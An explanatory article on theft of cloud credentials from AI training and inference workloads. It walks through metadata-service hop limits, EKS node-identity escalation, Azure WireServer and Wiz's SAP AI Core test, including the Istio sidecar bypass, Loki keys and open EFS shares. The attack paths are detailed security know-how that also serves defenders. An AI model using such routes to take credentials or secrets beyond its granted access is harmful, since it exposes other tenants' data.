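# Theft of cloud credentials from AI training and inference workloads

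## How AI jobs get access to cloud data

A cloud credential is a key, token or certificate that a program presents to a cloud service to show that it may read a file, query a database or start a machine. A training job, which adjusts a model to fit a body of data, needs credentials to fetch that data and store the finished model. Inference, in which a finished model answers requests, needs them to fetch the model. Many companies rent the machines for both from an AI service, which often runs several customers' programs on the same hardware. Credential theft in this setting means that someone who controls or can influence one of those programs obtains a credential belonging to someone else and uses it to open storage, databases or other customers' data.

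Cloud providers call a customer of a shared service a tenant. Sharing makes the business profitable. Şenel, Mouchet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multitenant Containers as a Service (CaaS) for Clouds and Edge Clouds* that a provider can sell parts of one physical machine to many tenants, and that tenants pay less if they accept imperfect isolation from other tenants.

### A training job from upload to result

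SAP AI Core, a service on which customers of the German software company SAP train and run models, is a convenient example because SAP documents it in detail and outside researchers have tested it. The customer first places a dataset in an object store, a cloud service that keeps files in named collections, or buckets (Amazon's S3 is the best known). According to SAP's *Training an ML model*, the customer then gives SAP AI Core access rights to that store and submits a workflow. The workflow specifies the input and output, the containers to run and the computing power they need. A container is a packaged program that has its own view of files and network but shares the kernel, the operating system's core, with everything else on the machine.

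When the cloud-security company Wiz tested the service, the workflow file then caused Kubernetes to start a new pod, according to Wiz's 2024 account, *SAPwned*. Kubernetes is the open-source system that most large clouds offer for running containers, and a pod is the smallest unit it schedules. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, a pod consists of one or more containers that share a network address and can share storage. Kubernetes assigns each pod to a node, which is a machine, usually a virtual one, and manages a group of nodes together as a cluster.

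The pod in Wiz's test held the researchers' container and a sidecar, which is a helper container in the same pod. The sidecar was a network proxy from the Istio project, meant to limit which addresses the customer's code could reach.

The workflow engine copies the dataset into the pod's container, the customer's code trains on it, and the engine copies the resulting model back to the same object store, where SAP AI Core registers it for deployment. Amazon Web Services (AWS) follows much the same pattern in its SageMaker service. AWS's *SageMaker Training and Inference Toolkits* describes one folder for input data from S3, another for the customer's script and a third for the model. AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output* explains that the service copies the model folder out. In a design like this, the customer's program can work on the data without handling a storage key.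 Some part of the service still has to hold that key, so the key's safety depends on whether the customer's program can reach that part.

Providers that put many tenants in one cluster commonly separate them by namespace, a named division of the cluster. SAP AI Core, for example, gives each of a customer's "resource groups" a namespace. A namespace alone does not block network traffic, and by default every pod in a cluster can communicate with every other pod, according to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*. To restrict this, an operator has to write network policies and install a network plugin that enforces them, because Kubernetes ignores the policies otherwise. The same page describes containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines, because containers share a kernel, and describes sandboxing as a common recommendation for untrusted code. Sandboxing runs each pod in its own virtual machine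 or on a substitute kernel.

Zheng, Zhuang and Guo of the Chinese cloud company Alibaba argued in *A Multi-Tenant Framework for Cloud Container Services* (2021) that Kubernetes, by design, lacks adequate support for tenants who do not trust one another. Commercial container services mostly avoid this problem. Şenel and colleagues found that these services give each customer a whole cluster, which leaves capacity idle. An AI service that puts its customers in one cluster saves the expense of idle capacity but has to keep those customers separate itself.

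### An inference request

An inference request looks harmless by comparison because the user supplies only data, such as a sentence or an image. A pod that has loaded the model computes an answer, and the service sends it back.

In 2024, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, ran a service that let people try out models on its machines. Wiz, which tested the service, noted that any user could upload a model and Hugging Face would provide the resources to run it. The uploaded model ran in a pod in a cluster on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The person who supplies the model to an inference service therefore deserves more scrutiny than the person who queries it, because of what a model file can contain.

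### The credentials in and around a pod

The simplest credential is the long-lived access key, typically an identifier and a secret string that stay valid until somebody replaces or cancels them. SAP AI Core relies on customers to supply keys of this type. According to SAP's manual, each customer must register a storage secret named "default" for saving the trained model, or the training pipeline will fail. The secret contains an access key for Amazon S3 or, for Google's storage, the private key of a service account, which is an account for a program. Customers also register passwords for the registries that hold their container images, and they are responsible for replacing all of these credentials periodically.

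A customer's stored keys can give access to systems well outside the AI service. Wiz's test account held keys to the researchers' accounts on AWS, an SAP HANA database and Docker Hub, a public registry. How much a thief gains depends on each key's permissions. A key to one bucket of model files is a much smaller loss than a key to a company's whole storage account, and SAP tells customers to keep only models and their associated data in the bucket.

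SAP's manual also shows where a secret becomes readable. Customers can store "generic" secrets and attach them to a container as files or as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Storage and registry keys cannot be attached this way. The management interface returns a generic secret's name, labels and creation date, but never its value. Inside the container, the value must be in usable form because the program needs it, and any other code running there can generally read it too.

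Temporary credentials reduce part of the risk because they expire. In AWS, an administrator defines a role, which is a set of permissions, and attaches it to a machine. AWS's *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties* (2023) describes how the cloud then gives the machine temporary, rotating credentials for that role through the metadata service, an address reachable from inside the machine that returns information about it. When the machine is a node in a cluster, the role is called the node role. A node role is awkward because it belongs to the whole node, whose pods may belong to several tenants. A workload identity is more precise because it gives one workload its own cloud permissions, so the workload doesn't need to use the node's.

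Kubernetes also has a credential for its own internal use, the service-account token. A service account gives the processes in a pod an identity within the cluster, and the token proves that identity to the API server, the component that takes instructions for the whole cluster. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that Kubernetes places a token in every pod unless someone turns this off. The token lasts an hour by default, and an agent on the node renews it before it expires. Deleting the pod invalidates the token, and there is no other specific way to cancel it.

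Before version 1.22, Kubernetes created long-term tokens automatically, and an operator can still make a non-expiring one by hand. The newer tokens expire after an hour, but a service outside the cluster that checks only a token's signature, without validating it through the API server, will accept it until then even if its pod has been deleted.

A service-account token addressed to the API server does not give direct access to cloud storage. Its usefulness to an attacker depends on what the API server allows that account to do. A token for an account that can read the cluster's stored secrets is very useful, since those secrets can include customers' long-lived keys.

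### Why a stolen credential works elsewhere

Most of these credentials work for anyone who has a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use "without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key". AWS keys work differently, because the holder uses a secret key to sign each request, but anyone who has copied that key can sign requests too.

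Cloud storage is usually reachable from the open internet. When a request arrives, the service checks whether the credential is valid and whether the identity behind it has permission, but it does not check where the request came from unless someone has configured it to. An AWS credential works from anywhere on the internet by default, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec's summary of a talk about Netflix's efforts to change that for its own machines. A thief who copies a key from a node can therefore use it from their own laptop.

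A customer can add a policy that checks where a request comes from. This used to be laborious on AWS because customers had to write network identifiers or addresses into many separate policies. Since 2023, every credential that AWS issues to a machine has included the identity of the machine's private network and the machine's internal address. A policy can compare those values with the origin of a request and deny the request if it comes from anywhere other than that machine. This does not stop a thief who sends requests from the same machine, and it does not work for a long-lived key that a customer has given to an AI service, because the key was not issued to a particular machine.

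### Services that run strangers' code by design

AI services let customers run their own code on the provider's machines, because training is whatever the customer's program does. In most other computing services, a stranger could do this only by breaching security. Wiz's researchers ran their own code inside SAP AI Core "by design – no vulnerability needed", as ordinary customers with basic permissions.

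Loading a model for inference can also run code, because some model files contain instructions as well as data. Pickle, a Python format long used for saving models, lets a file include instructions that Python carries out while it rebuilds the saved object. Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and marks dangerous ones, but Wiz found that at the time of the 2024 test, Hugging Face would still run a marked model because much of its community relied on the format. Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, stores only the model's numbers and a short description of them, which leaves no room for instructions.

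A safe file format does not remove the risk, because many models come with separate program files. A developer who invents a new model architecture has to publish the code that defines it, or every user would have to rewrite that code. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is on five model-sharing sites, the only ones on a list of 15 that were public, could be searched in full and supported custom code on loading. They counted a repository (the folder holding a model's files) if it had the tag "custom_code" or contained a Python file with one of the names that the standard loading software looks for. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading software, they counted every repository.

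| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Share of the platform | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.7% | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.2% | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.6% | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | all | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | all | 16 |

The total is about 46,000, which the researchers report as "around 45,000". They then followed function calls to find the code that the loading process could reach, and kept 67,009 of 128,487 Python files.

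The headline figure counts repositories containing code that can run on loading. On Hugging Face, this code runs only if the user switches on a setting to trust remote code. That may offer little protection, since in some of the 600-odd developer discussions the team read, people believed the setting only allowed descriptive data to load. The total probably also counts some models twice, because OpenCSG's numbers jumped in 2024 after it began copying repositories from other sites in bulk. However, it excludes pickle files, so in that respect it is too low. The figure measures exposure and gives little indication of how many repositories are malicious. A scan for known malicious patterns mostly found file-format markers and signs of virtual machines, which Siddiq and colleagues do not treat as confirmed malware.

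The study establishes that code from strangers is a normal, though proportionally small, part of loading models, and that none of the five platforms fully sandboxes it. When a company's training job loads a model that includes such code, the code runs with whatever access the job has.

### Three starting points

How far an attacker can get depends a good deal on where they start, so reports of credential theft are hard to compare without considering each attacker's starting point.

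A tenant running its own code has legitimate access to a container and already holds its own keys. A malicious tenant would therefore target credentials it was never supposed to see: the node role's credentials, the provider's internal passwords, and other tenants' secrets. Wiz's researchers started from this position at both SAP and Hugging Face, so their results are evidence about the isolation between tenants.

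An outsider who has broken into a workload may have the same technical abilities, but in somebody else's container. This attacker can complete the theft within the first minute, because the customer's data, environment variables and tokens are already within reach and there is no need to break the isolation between tenants. The attacker could get in through, for example, a flaw in an internet-facing application or a poisoned model. According to Siddiq and colleagues, a poisoned model might arrive as a doctored copy of a popular model, through a trusted publisher's hijacked account, or through tampering with the download or a stored copy.

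Server-side request forgery is a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider cannot reach. For example, an AI application may accept a link to an image and fetch the image for the model. If the application does not check the link, a user can supply an internal address, such as that of the metadata service, and the server will send a request there. The outsider cannot run programs on the server or browse its files, and often has little control over the form of the request. But the metadata service returns credentials in reply to requests, so if the application passes the reply back, the outsider has a working cloud credential and no longer needs the flaw. Attackers use such flaws to steal AWS machine credentials, which was part of Netflix's reason for wanting credentials that work only on its own machines.

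## Why a container can obtain its machine's cloud credentials

A cloud machine may need credentials within seconds of starting, before anyone has logged in, to download software, attach a disk or join a cluster. A large cluster adds and removes machines all day. An administrator could copy a long-lived key onto each machine, but such keys are hard to replace and easy to leave behind in a file. Cloud providers built the metadata service to avoid this. The original version spared customers from distributing keys by hand, AWS explains in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, the 2019 post that introduced the second version.

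### How a machine gets its credentials

AWS, Azure and Google all provide machine credentials through the internal address 169.254.169.254. On an AWS machine that has a role, a program first requests the role's name from this address, then sends a second request that includes the name. The service returns temporary credentials consisting of an access key, its secret and a session token. The program fetches a new set in the same way before the credentials expire.

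The service does not check which program sent the request. Only software on the machine can reach the address, so the service treats every caller as the machine itself. That assumption was sensible when a virtual machine ran one company's application, but it fails on a shared node. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* states that Azure's version does not authenticate callers, that every process on the virtual machine can use it, and that customers should regard whatever it returns as shared among all the applications there.

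### Protection against forged requests

Version 1 of AWS's metadata service answers the kind of plain web request a browser sends to fetch a page. This makes server-side request forgery easy, because an attacker often controls only the address of the request, and version 1 requires nothing more.

Version 2 adds a step in which the program obtains a secret session token, as AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata* explains. The program first sends a PUT request, a type that web services use for storing things and that browsers seldom send. The request must include a header (a labelled line of extra information) stating how long the session should last, from one second to six hours. The service replies with the token, which the program includes in a header of every later request. The token works only on the machine where the session began.

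AWS chose these requirements to block particular kinds of forged request. Some misconfigured website firewalls pass an outsider's request unchanged to internal addresses, but AWS found that the vast majority of them do not permit PUT requests. Reverse proxies, which are servers that relay visitors' requests to machines behind them, normally add an X-Forwarded-For header recording the original sender, and version 2 refuses to issue a token when it finds that header. An outsider exploiting a request-forgery flaw now has to make the server send a PUT request with a chosen header, read the token in the reply, and make the server send another request containing it, which most such flaws do not allow.

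Google and Microsoft each require a single fixed header on every request. Google's is "Metadata-Flavor: Google", which is meant to indicate that the sender intended to query the metadata service. Azure's is "Metadata: true", and Azure also rejects requests that contain X-Forwarded-For, as AWS's version 2 does. These headers stop an outsider who controls only the address a request is sent to, but they don't identify the sender, because both values are public and never change.

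AWS argued that a fixed header is too little protection, because it had found many flaws that also let an attacker set headers. It called the combination of requirements in its version 2 "always strictly more effective". AWS had a commercial interest in that comparison and gave no figures, but the ranking follows from the design, since version 2 requires the caller to set a header, use an unusual type of request and include a value from an earlier reply. The advantage disappears on an AWS machine that still accepts version 1, as machines do by default unless their image or settings change that. Such a machine is easier to exploit than one on Google or Azure, because a plain request with no special header succeeds.

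None of this hinders code already running in a pod. A training script can send a PUT request, set a header, read the reply and use the token, and AWS's software libraries do this automatically. The service gives a token to every caller that asks in the right form, so the token doesn't show who the caller is. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns that enforcing version 2 is not enough to keep pods away from a node's credentials.

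Azure has a newer, optional protocol that checks the caller's identity. According to Microsoft, an agent inside the virtual machine identifies the program that sent each metadata request, checks it against a list of permitted programs, and signs the requests it approves. Ubuntu, whose operating system supports the protocol, describes traditional metadata services as "default-open within a VM".

### Counting network steps

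On AWS, a setting called the hop limit can keep a pod from obtaining the node's credentials. Every network packet carries a counter, which typically starts at 64. Each device that forwards the packet subtracts 1, and a device that brings the counter to 0 discards the packet. By default, AWS starts the counter at 1 for the reply containing the session token, so the reply cannot leave the machine. In 2019, AWS explained this as a precaution for machines misconfigured as routers or private-network gateways, which might otherwise forward the token to an outsider.

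The precaution also affects pods, because an ordinary pod has its own network inside the node, and the node forwards packets to and from that network as a router would. With a limit of 1, a program running directly on the node gets its reply because the node doesn't have to forward it. If the program is in a pod, the node has to forward the reply, so it subtracts 1 from the limit, reaches 0 and discards the reply. With a limit of 2, the subtraction leaves 1 and the reply reaches the pod.

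Some pods use the node's network, usually because they manage networking or monitor the machine. The metadata service's reply reaches these pods without being forwarded, so a hop limit of 1 doesn't block it. AWS's guidance for companies that serve many tenants from one cluster, *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*, therefore recommends forbidding untrusted pods from using the node's network.

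A hop limit of 1 protects the node's credentials only if the machine also refuses version 1 of the metadata service. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, the limit applies only to the reply to the PUT request. If the machine accepts version 1, a program in a pod can skip the token and send a plain request. This can happen by accident. AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a best-practice guide for its managed Kubernetes service, describes pods that request a token, time out waiting for the reply and fall back to version 1.

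| Where the program runs | Version 2 only, limit 1 | Version 2 only, limit 2 | Version 1 also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the node | Gets credentials | Gets credentials | Gets credentials |
| In a pod with its own network | Gets nothing | Gets credentials | Gets credentials at either limit |
| In a pod on the node's network | Gets credentials | Gets credentials | Gets credentials |

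### Which limit a cluster has

EKS is Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) described a hop limit of 1 as incompatible with containers on Kubernetes. AWS therefore raised the limit to 2 for new and updated managed node groups, which are sets of nodes that AWS creates and updates for the customer. Many programs in pods relied on the metadata service. *AWS EKS vulnerability*, by an engineer who blogs as wcarlsen, reports that several of them failed when he lowered the limit to 1. For example, the component that manages load balancers could no longer find out which network it was in, and a tool that checks for new container images could no longer download them.

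AWS has since moved back towards a limit of 1, but not everywhere. AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023* gives a default of 1 for managed node groups created without a launch template, which is a saved list of settings for new machines. If the customer's template names a custom machine image, the default is 2. The Amazon Linux 2023 image also specifies 2, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*, so that containers will work. When these values conflict, a setting made at launch overrides the account's default, which overrides the image's. In EKS Auto Mode, where AWS runs the nodes, AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane* gives a limit of 1 and says version 2 of the metadata service is required. The customer cannot change this on a running machine.

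| How the node came about | Versions accepted | Hop limit | Can an ordinary pod get the node's credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with no preference set anywhere | 1 and 2 | 1 | Yes, through version 1 |
| Virtual machine from the Amazon Linux 2023 image | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| EKS node from the eksctl tool or AWS's CloudFormation templates, as AWS's best-practice guide describes them | 1 and 2 | 2 | Yes |
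| EKS managed node group, Amazon Linux 2023, custom image in a launch template | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| EKS managed node group, Amazon Linux 2023, no launch template | 2 | 1 | No |
| EKS Auto Mode | 2 | 1 | No |

AWS's advice conflicts in the same way as its defaults. *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* suggests that customers whose containers get slow or missing replies consider raising the hop limit to 2. The EKS best-practice guide tells customers to set it to 1 so that pods don't inherit the node's permissions. An administrator repairing a failing container will probably find the suggestion to raise the limit and may never see the warning.

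### What a pod gains from the node role

The node role gives direct access to some AWS services. According to AWS, the role's standard permissions effectively allow every pod on a node to attach and detach network interfaces, reassign IP addresses and download container images from the company's registry. In wcarlsen's experience, node roles also commonly allow reading from Parameter Store, an AWS service that stores configuration values and that some teams use for passwords.

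Giving a pod its own workload identity does not remove its access to the node role's credentials. AWS's libraries will use the workload identity first, but code in the pod can still request the node role's credentials from the metadata service. AWS adds that if access to the metadata service is unrestricted, containers may also be able to obtain the credentials of other pods on the same node.

On EKS, the node role also identifies the node to Kubernetes, a use that does not appear in its list of AWS permissions.

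### From node role to node identity

Each node runs an agent called the kubelet, which starts the node's pods and reports on them. The kubelet takes its instructions from the API server, so the API server needs some proof that it is talking to a real node. EKS uses the node role for this:

1. The kubelet signs a request to the AWS service that tells callers whose credentials they are using. It does not send the request.
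2. It wraps the signed request in a token and gives the token to the API server.
3. The API server passes the token to an authentication component, which sends the signed request to AWS and receives the name of the role.
4. EKS looks up the role in a table that matches AWS roles to Kubernetes identities. By default, the node role corresponds to the identity of a node, with the name of that particular machine.

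The token lasts 15 minutes, and whoever holds the role's credentials can make another. All the nodes in a group may share one role, but AWS labels each machine's temporary credentials with that machine's identifier. A pod that takes them therefore gets only its own node's identity.

In the third step, AWS confirms that the signature belongs to the role, but it cannot confirm that the kubelet made it. Any program that has obtained the node role's credentials can therefore go through the same steps. *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) demonstrates this from a pod with minimal permissions. It also points out that the exchange works after an administrator has removed every AWS permission from the role, because Kubernetes needs only the role's name. The API server of an EKS cluster is reachable from the internet by default, so the attacker can complete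 the attack from another computer.

The node identity can read secrets because the kubelet has to deliver them to containers. When a pod's description calls for a database password, for example, the kubelet fetches the password and places it in the container. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, each kubelet can read only the secrets related to pods on its own node and, since version 1.34, only those pods' descriptions. In version 1.6, every node could read every secret in the cluster, according to Kubernetes' design proposal for the rule. But the limit applies to each node as a whole, so if a node runs pods from a dozen namespaces, its identity can read every secret those pods use.

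Trinh and Nguyen found that the node identity can also request service-account tokens for the other pods on its node. On a test cluster, they placed a pod with full administrative rights next to the one they controlled, requested the administrative pod's token and took over the cluster. They chose that pod's rights for the test, so the result shows what is possible when an unusually powerful pod is on the same node. In November 2023 they added a more ordinary case. The account of cert-manager, a tool that many clusters use to manage encryption certificates, had full permissions over pods, which they could use to take control of the cluster in a few steps.

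Storage drivers and networking components are also a concern because a copy of each runs on every node. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* tells customers to treat these components' permissions as accessible from every node in the cluster.

### Whether this is a flaw in EKS

In September 2026, the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK concluded in *Breaking Namespace Isolation on EKS via AWS Authentication Design* that namespaces on EKS are not a reliable security boundary. In one of its two scenarios, an attacker has broken into an ordinary pod with no Kubernetes permissions. The attacker obtains the node role, exchanges it for the node identity, lists the pods on the node and reads the secrets of a payment service in another namespace.

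The other scenario starts with stolen credentials for a developer who has full rights within one namespace and none outside it. Those rights include creating a DaemonSet, which makes Kubernetes run one copy of a pod on every node. Administrators can mark nodes to keep ordinary pods off them, but the attacker can specify in the pod's description that it tolerates the marks. The attacker then has a pod on every node and repeats the exchange from each one.

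SCHUTZWERK reported the issue to AWS before publishing. AWS replied that the behavior is intended and that it does not consider it a vulnerability. SCHUTZWERK agreed that each component works as designed, but said the danger comes from combining them. Nodes need credentials, kubelets need secrets, and teams need to be able to create pods, but together these let one team read another's secrets even if nobody has made a mistake in the permissions. SCHUTZWERK also noted that in a standard Kubernetes cluster, the kubelet proves its identity with a certificate in a protected file, which an ordinary container cannot read.

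AWS states plainly in its documentation that pods can inherit the node's role, and it tells customers how to prevent this. It does the same in its guidance for multi-tenant services, whose operators most need to know. By default, Auto Mode and the simplest kind of managed node group now block pods from obtaining the node's credentials. If a customer runs untrusted code on a node that allows this, AWS can fairly point out that it published a warning.

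SCHUTZWERK overstates how widely the problem applies. It says that any workload on an EKS node can obtain the credentials and that managed node groups have a default limit of 2. AWS's current documentation lists a default of 1 for managed node groups that run Amazon Linux 2023 without a launch template, and AWS stopped publishing EKS images for the older Amazon Linux 2 in November 2025. The two scenarios are worked examples with placeholder account numbers, so they illustrate the design but aren't evidence about any particular company's cluster.

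On the main point, though, SCHUTZWERK has the better argument. AWS's answer settles whether there is a bug to fix, but a company deciding whether to put two customers on one node needs to know whether the separation between them will hold. On a node with a limit of 2, it does not, even though the namespace permissions look correct to the administrator. The documented protection depends on a virtual machine setting that the person writing the Kubernetes permissions may never have looked at.

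### An example with 200 pods

Suppose a cluster has 10 nodes with 20 pods on each. An attacker who obtains one node's identity can read the secrets of the 20 pods on that node. A tenant who can place a pod on every node can read the secrets of all 200 pods.

These figures apply when every node has a limit of 2 or accepts version 1, the attacker has a pod on each node in question, and no pod's service account has wider permissions. The 20 pods include the attacker's own. A single pod with a powerful account, such as the one Trinh and Nguyen placed on their test cluster, could raise the first 10% to 100%.

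The percentages refer to pods, and they understate the loss when several pods use the same secret. If five copies of an inference service each run on a different node in a group of ten and share one database password, an attacker on one randomly chosen node has a 50% chance of getting that password. An attacker on three randomly chosen nodes has about a 92% chance, because only 10 of the 120 ways to choose three nodes avoid all five copies.

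Customers of an AI service usually submit jobs and may not be allowed to create a DaemonSet, but they could still reach several nodes by submitting many jobs. If Kubernetes placed each of ten jobs at random on one of ten nodes, each node would have about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of receiving none, so the jobs would reach 6.5 nodes on average. Real placement depends on free capacity and the provider's rules. A large training job may also fill a whole machine, leaving few other pods on it besides the provider's own components.

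### WireServer, an Azure exposure that Microsoft fixed

Azure once had a similar weakness, which let an attacker in one pod reach every node. *"WireServing" Up Credentials* (McClendon, McNamara and Paullus, 2024) explains that it affected clusters on Azure's managed Kubernetes service that used two particular Azure options for networking and network policy. The attacker needed to run commands in a pod, but did not need administrator rights there or access to the node's network. Researchers at Mandiant, Google's security company, reported the weakness to Microsoft, which fixed the underlying issue before they published.

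The exposure came from WireServer, an undocumented component, separate from the metadata service, that Azure uses to set up virtual machines. A pod could download from WireServer both the encrypted settings that had configured the node and the key to decrypt them. The settings included a bootstrap token, a secret that lets a new machine request a certificate proving that it belongs to the cluster.

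The token was not tied to one machine. The researchers listed the cluster's nodes and used the token to request a certificate in the name of an existing node, and Azure's service signed it automatically. With that certificate they could read the secrets of every pod on the node, under the same Kubernetes rule that applies on EKS. They could repeat this for each node without placing a pod on it. An attacker who controlled one pod in the 200-pod cluster could have read the secrets of all 200.

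Google had dealt with the same kind of theft earlier. Its security team presented the attack with the e-commerce company Shopify in 2018. Google first put a filter in front of the metadata service to hide the token, then in 2019 replaced the filter with a method in which the node proves its identity through a virtual security chip. Only an administrator on the node can use the chip, and the proof is valid only for that node. All new clusters on Google's service have used this method by default since January 2021. McClendon and colleagues work for Google, the company they praise, but the history supports SCHUTZWERK's claim that a node can prove its identity without a credential that any pod might fetch over the network.

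### Conditions that vary from cluster to cluster

The documents show that a pod can obtain its node's credentials, and on EKS the secrets of the pods around it, if the node answers metadata requests from pods, people who don't trust one another share nodes, and the pods use secrets worth stealing. Documentation cannot show how often all three conditions hold. The published defaults are a poor guide, because AWS's account-level defaults do not affect existing machines, and a company may have raised the hop limit years ago to fix one program.

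These conditions held at Hugging Face, where Wiz's researchers exchanged a node role for a node identity in 2024. An intruder did the same there in July 2026, according to a note that Trinh and Nguyen added to their article. Among AWS customers more broadly, Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) reports that only 32% of virtual machines required version 2 of the metadata service, a figure that doesn't account for the hop limit.

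## The SAP AI Core test: file shares, logs and the internal network

A pod that cannot obtain its node's credentials may still reach other programs in the cluster, some of which hold their own credentials. Wiz's researchers took over SAP AI Core this way in early 2024, and their write-up does not mention the metadata service. They sent requests to a log store, six file shares and a program that installs software, none of which required a login.

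Wiz's researchers began with an ordinary training job to test whether a malicious customer could obtain other customers' secrets. According to SAP's *Security issue management*, the company invites outside researchers to report flaws in its cloud products, although its rewards program is invitation-only. Wiz doesn't say whether SAP approved this test in advance, but SAP treated the report as legitimate research and, according to Wiz, acknowledged the findings on its website.

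### A filter inside the customer's own pod

When the training job started, the researchers' pod could reach very few addresses. SAP enforced this limit with the Istio sidecar, a proxy in the same pod. The pod's network rules redirected outgoing traffic to the proxy, which allowed or blocked it. The proxy's own traffic was exempt because the rules would otherwise have sent it back to the proxy in an endless loop.

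The rules identified the proxy's traffic by its user number. Every program in a Linux container runs under a numbered user, and SAP let customers choose the number for their containers. An admission controller checked each pod's description before Kubernetes accepted it. The controller rejected the obviously dangerous options that the researchers tried, such as running as root, the administrator, but it accepted every other user number, including the proxy's. Once the researchers' container ran under that number, its traffic was exempt too.

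The controller also let the researchers' container share the sidecar's view of running programs, which allowed them to read the proxy's configuration. It contained an access token for Istiod, the central server that configures all the proxies. Istiod's privileges typically include reading the cluster's secrets, and Istio's *Security Model* compares them to those of the Kubernetes API server. Wiz does not report gaining those privileges from the proxy's token. The researchers used the token to read configuration from Istiod, which helped them understand the internal environment. They also scanned the network for services.

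SAP could have closed this hole by refusing the proxy's user number, but the design would still have been weak. A filter is reliable only if the users it restricts cannot tamper with it, and a sidecar runs in the same pod as those users' code. According to Istio's *Security Best Practices*, there is "minimal security boundary" between an application and its sidecar, and the application may be able to remove the redirection rules or replace the proxy. The redirection also covers only TCP, the protocol that carries web requests and most file transfers, so other kinds of traffic bypass the proxy. Istio does promise that a client cannot bypass another pod's sidecar, so a sidecar can protect its own pod from incoming requests, but it is a poor way to restrict that pod's outgoing traffic.

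This warning already appeared in the version 1.9 edition of Istio's *Security Best Practices*, which predates Wiz's test. Solo.io, which sells software for managing Istio, later argued in *Best Practices for Secure Istio Deployment with Gloo Mesh Core* that SAP had used the sidecar as an outbound firewall, a job it was not designed for. Istio's developers recommend sending outbound traffic through a separate gateway and adding a Kubernetes network policy that blocks outbound traffic that bypasses the gateway. The cluster's network plugin enforces that policy from outside the pod, so changing a user number inside the pod does not affect it.

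### AWS keys in the logging service's configuration

Loki, a log store from the software company Grafana Labs, collects the messages that programs write as they run. SAP's Loki server kept these messages in Amazon's S3 storage and needed AWS credentials to access it. Loki can return its own configuration on request. The researchers requested it, and the response included the AWS keys.

Those keys gave access to a bucket with a large quantity of logs from SAP AI Core's own services and from customers' pods. According to Wiz, SAP says the logs from its own services aren't sensitive. The customers' logs could still be, because they contain whatever each customer's program printed.

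Loki required no password because it has no built-in authentication. According to Grafana Labs' *Manage authentication*, operators should put a proxy in front of Loki to check who is calling, and Loki's standard installation package for Kubernetes includes one. Grafana Labs' older *Authentication* gives the same instruction. By default, each request to Loki must name a tenant, but the name is only a label that the proxy is responsible for setting correctly. A pod that can contact Loki directly avoids the proxy's check.

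SAP could have prevented the disclosure by requiring a client certificate, which Loki supports without a proxy. The researchers' pod would have had no suitable certificate, so Loki would have refused its connection. Replacing the written keys with a workload identity would have been a weaker remedy. It would have kept the keys out of Loki's configuration, but anyone able to contact Loki could still have requested the logs.

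Other operators have had similar trouble. In a thread on Grafana's community site, *Loki endpoints for config, metrics and ring*, an operator says a security audit flagged the unauthenticated configuration page and asks how to add a login. The reply is that this probably isn't possible, and that the operator should restrict access with a firewall. Red Hat engineers recorded a related fault in the company's logging product, which copied S3 keys from a Kubernetes secret into an ordinary configuration object. In March 2026, Red Hat (2026) listed a vulnerability in Tempo, another Grafana Labs product, whose configuration page displayed an encryption key for S3 data in plain text.

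### Six file shares with a folder for each customer

Amazon's Elastic File System (EFS) provides network file shares, which many machines can open at once as if they were local folders. This is useful in training, where several machines may need the same dataset. The researchers found six EFS shares on SAP's internal network and opened them with simple open-source tools and no credentials. The shares held large amounts of code and training data, sorted by customer ID. Wiz published partial listings from two of them, in which each folder belonged to a different customer.

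To use such a share, a client must first reach its port over the network. AWS customers control which clients can do so with firewall rules called security groups. AWS then applies the share's policy. According to AWS's *Using IAM to control access to file systems*, if the owner has not written a policy, the default one grants full access to any anonymous client that can connect, so that client can read and change the files.

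This default is easy to misunderstand. A new S3 bucket, by contrast, is closed to outsiders until its owner opens it. If an administrator requests the policy of an unmodified EFS share, AWS reports that no policy exists, which the administrator could reasonably take to mean that nobody has permission.

The owner can instead write a policy that requires a cloud identity. The client then connects with an AWS role, and AWS checks whether that role may read, write or act as the root user. Either the share's policy or the role's own policy can grant these permissions, so an administrator has to check both.

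Requiring an identity to open the file shares would have helped SAP only if each customer had a different one, because pods that all used the same role could still have opened every folder. AWS recommends combining roles with access points, which are separate entrances to a share that can each lead to a single directory. With one role and one access point per customer, a pod that reached the share could have opened only its own customer's folder.

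The tool used to create a share can affect whether it starts out open. In a question on AWS's support forum, *Trying to mount EFS on EC2 using AWS CDK but failing*, a user can't connect to a new share. According to the accepted answer, the cause is a restrictive policy that CDK, an AWS tool for creating cloud resources from code, adds even if the user didn't ask for one. The answer includes instructions for allowing anonymous access again.

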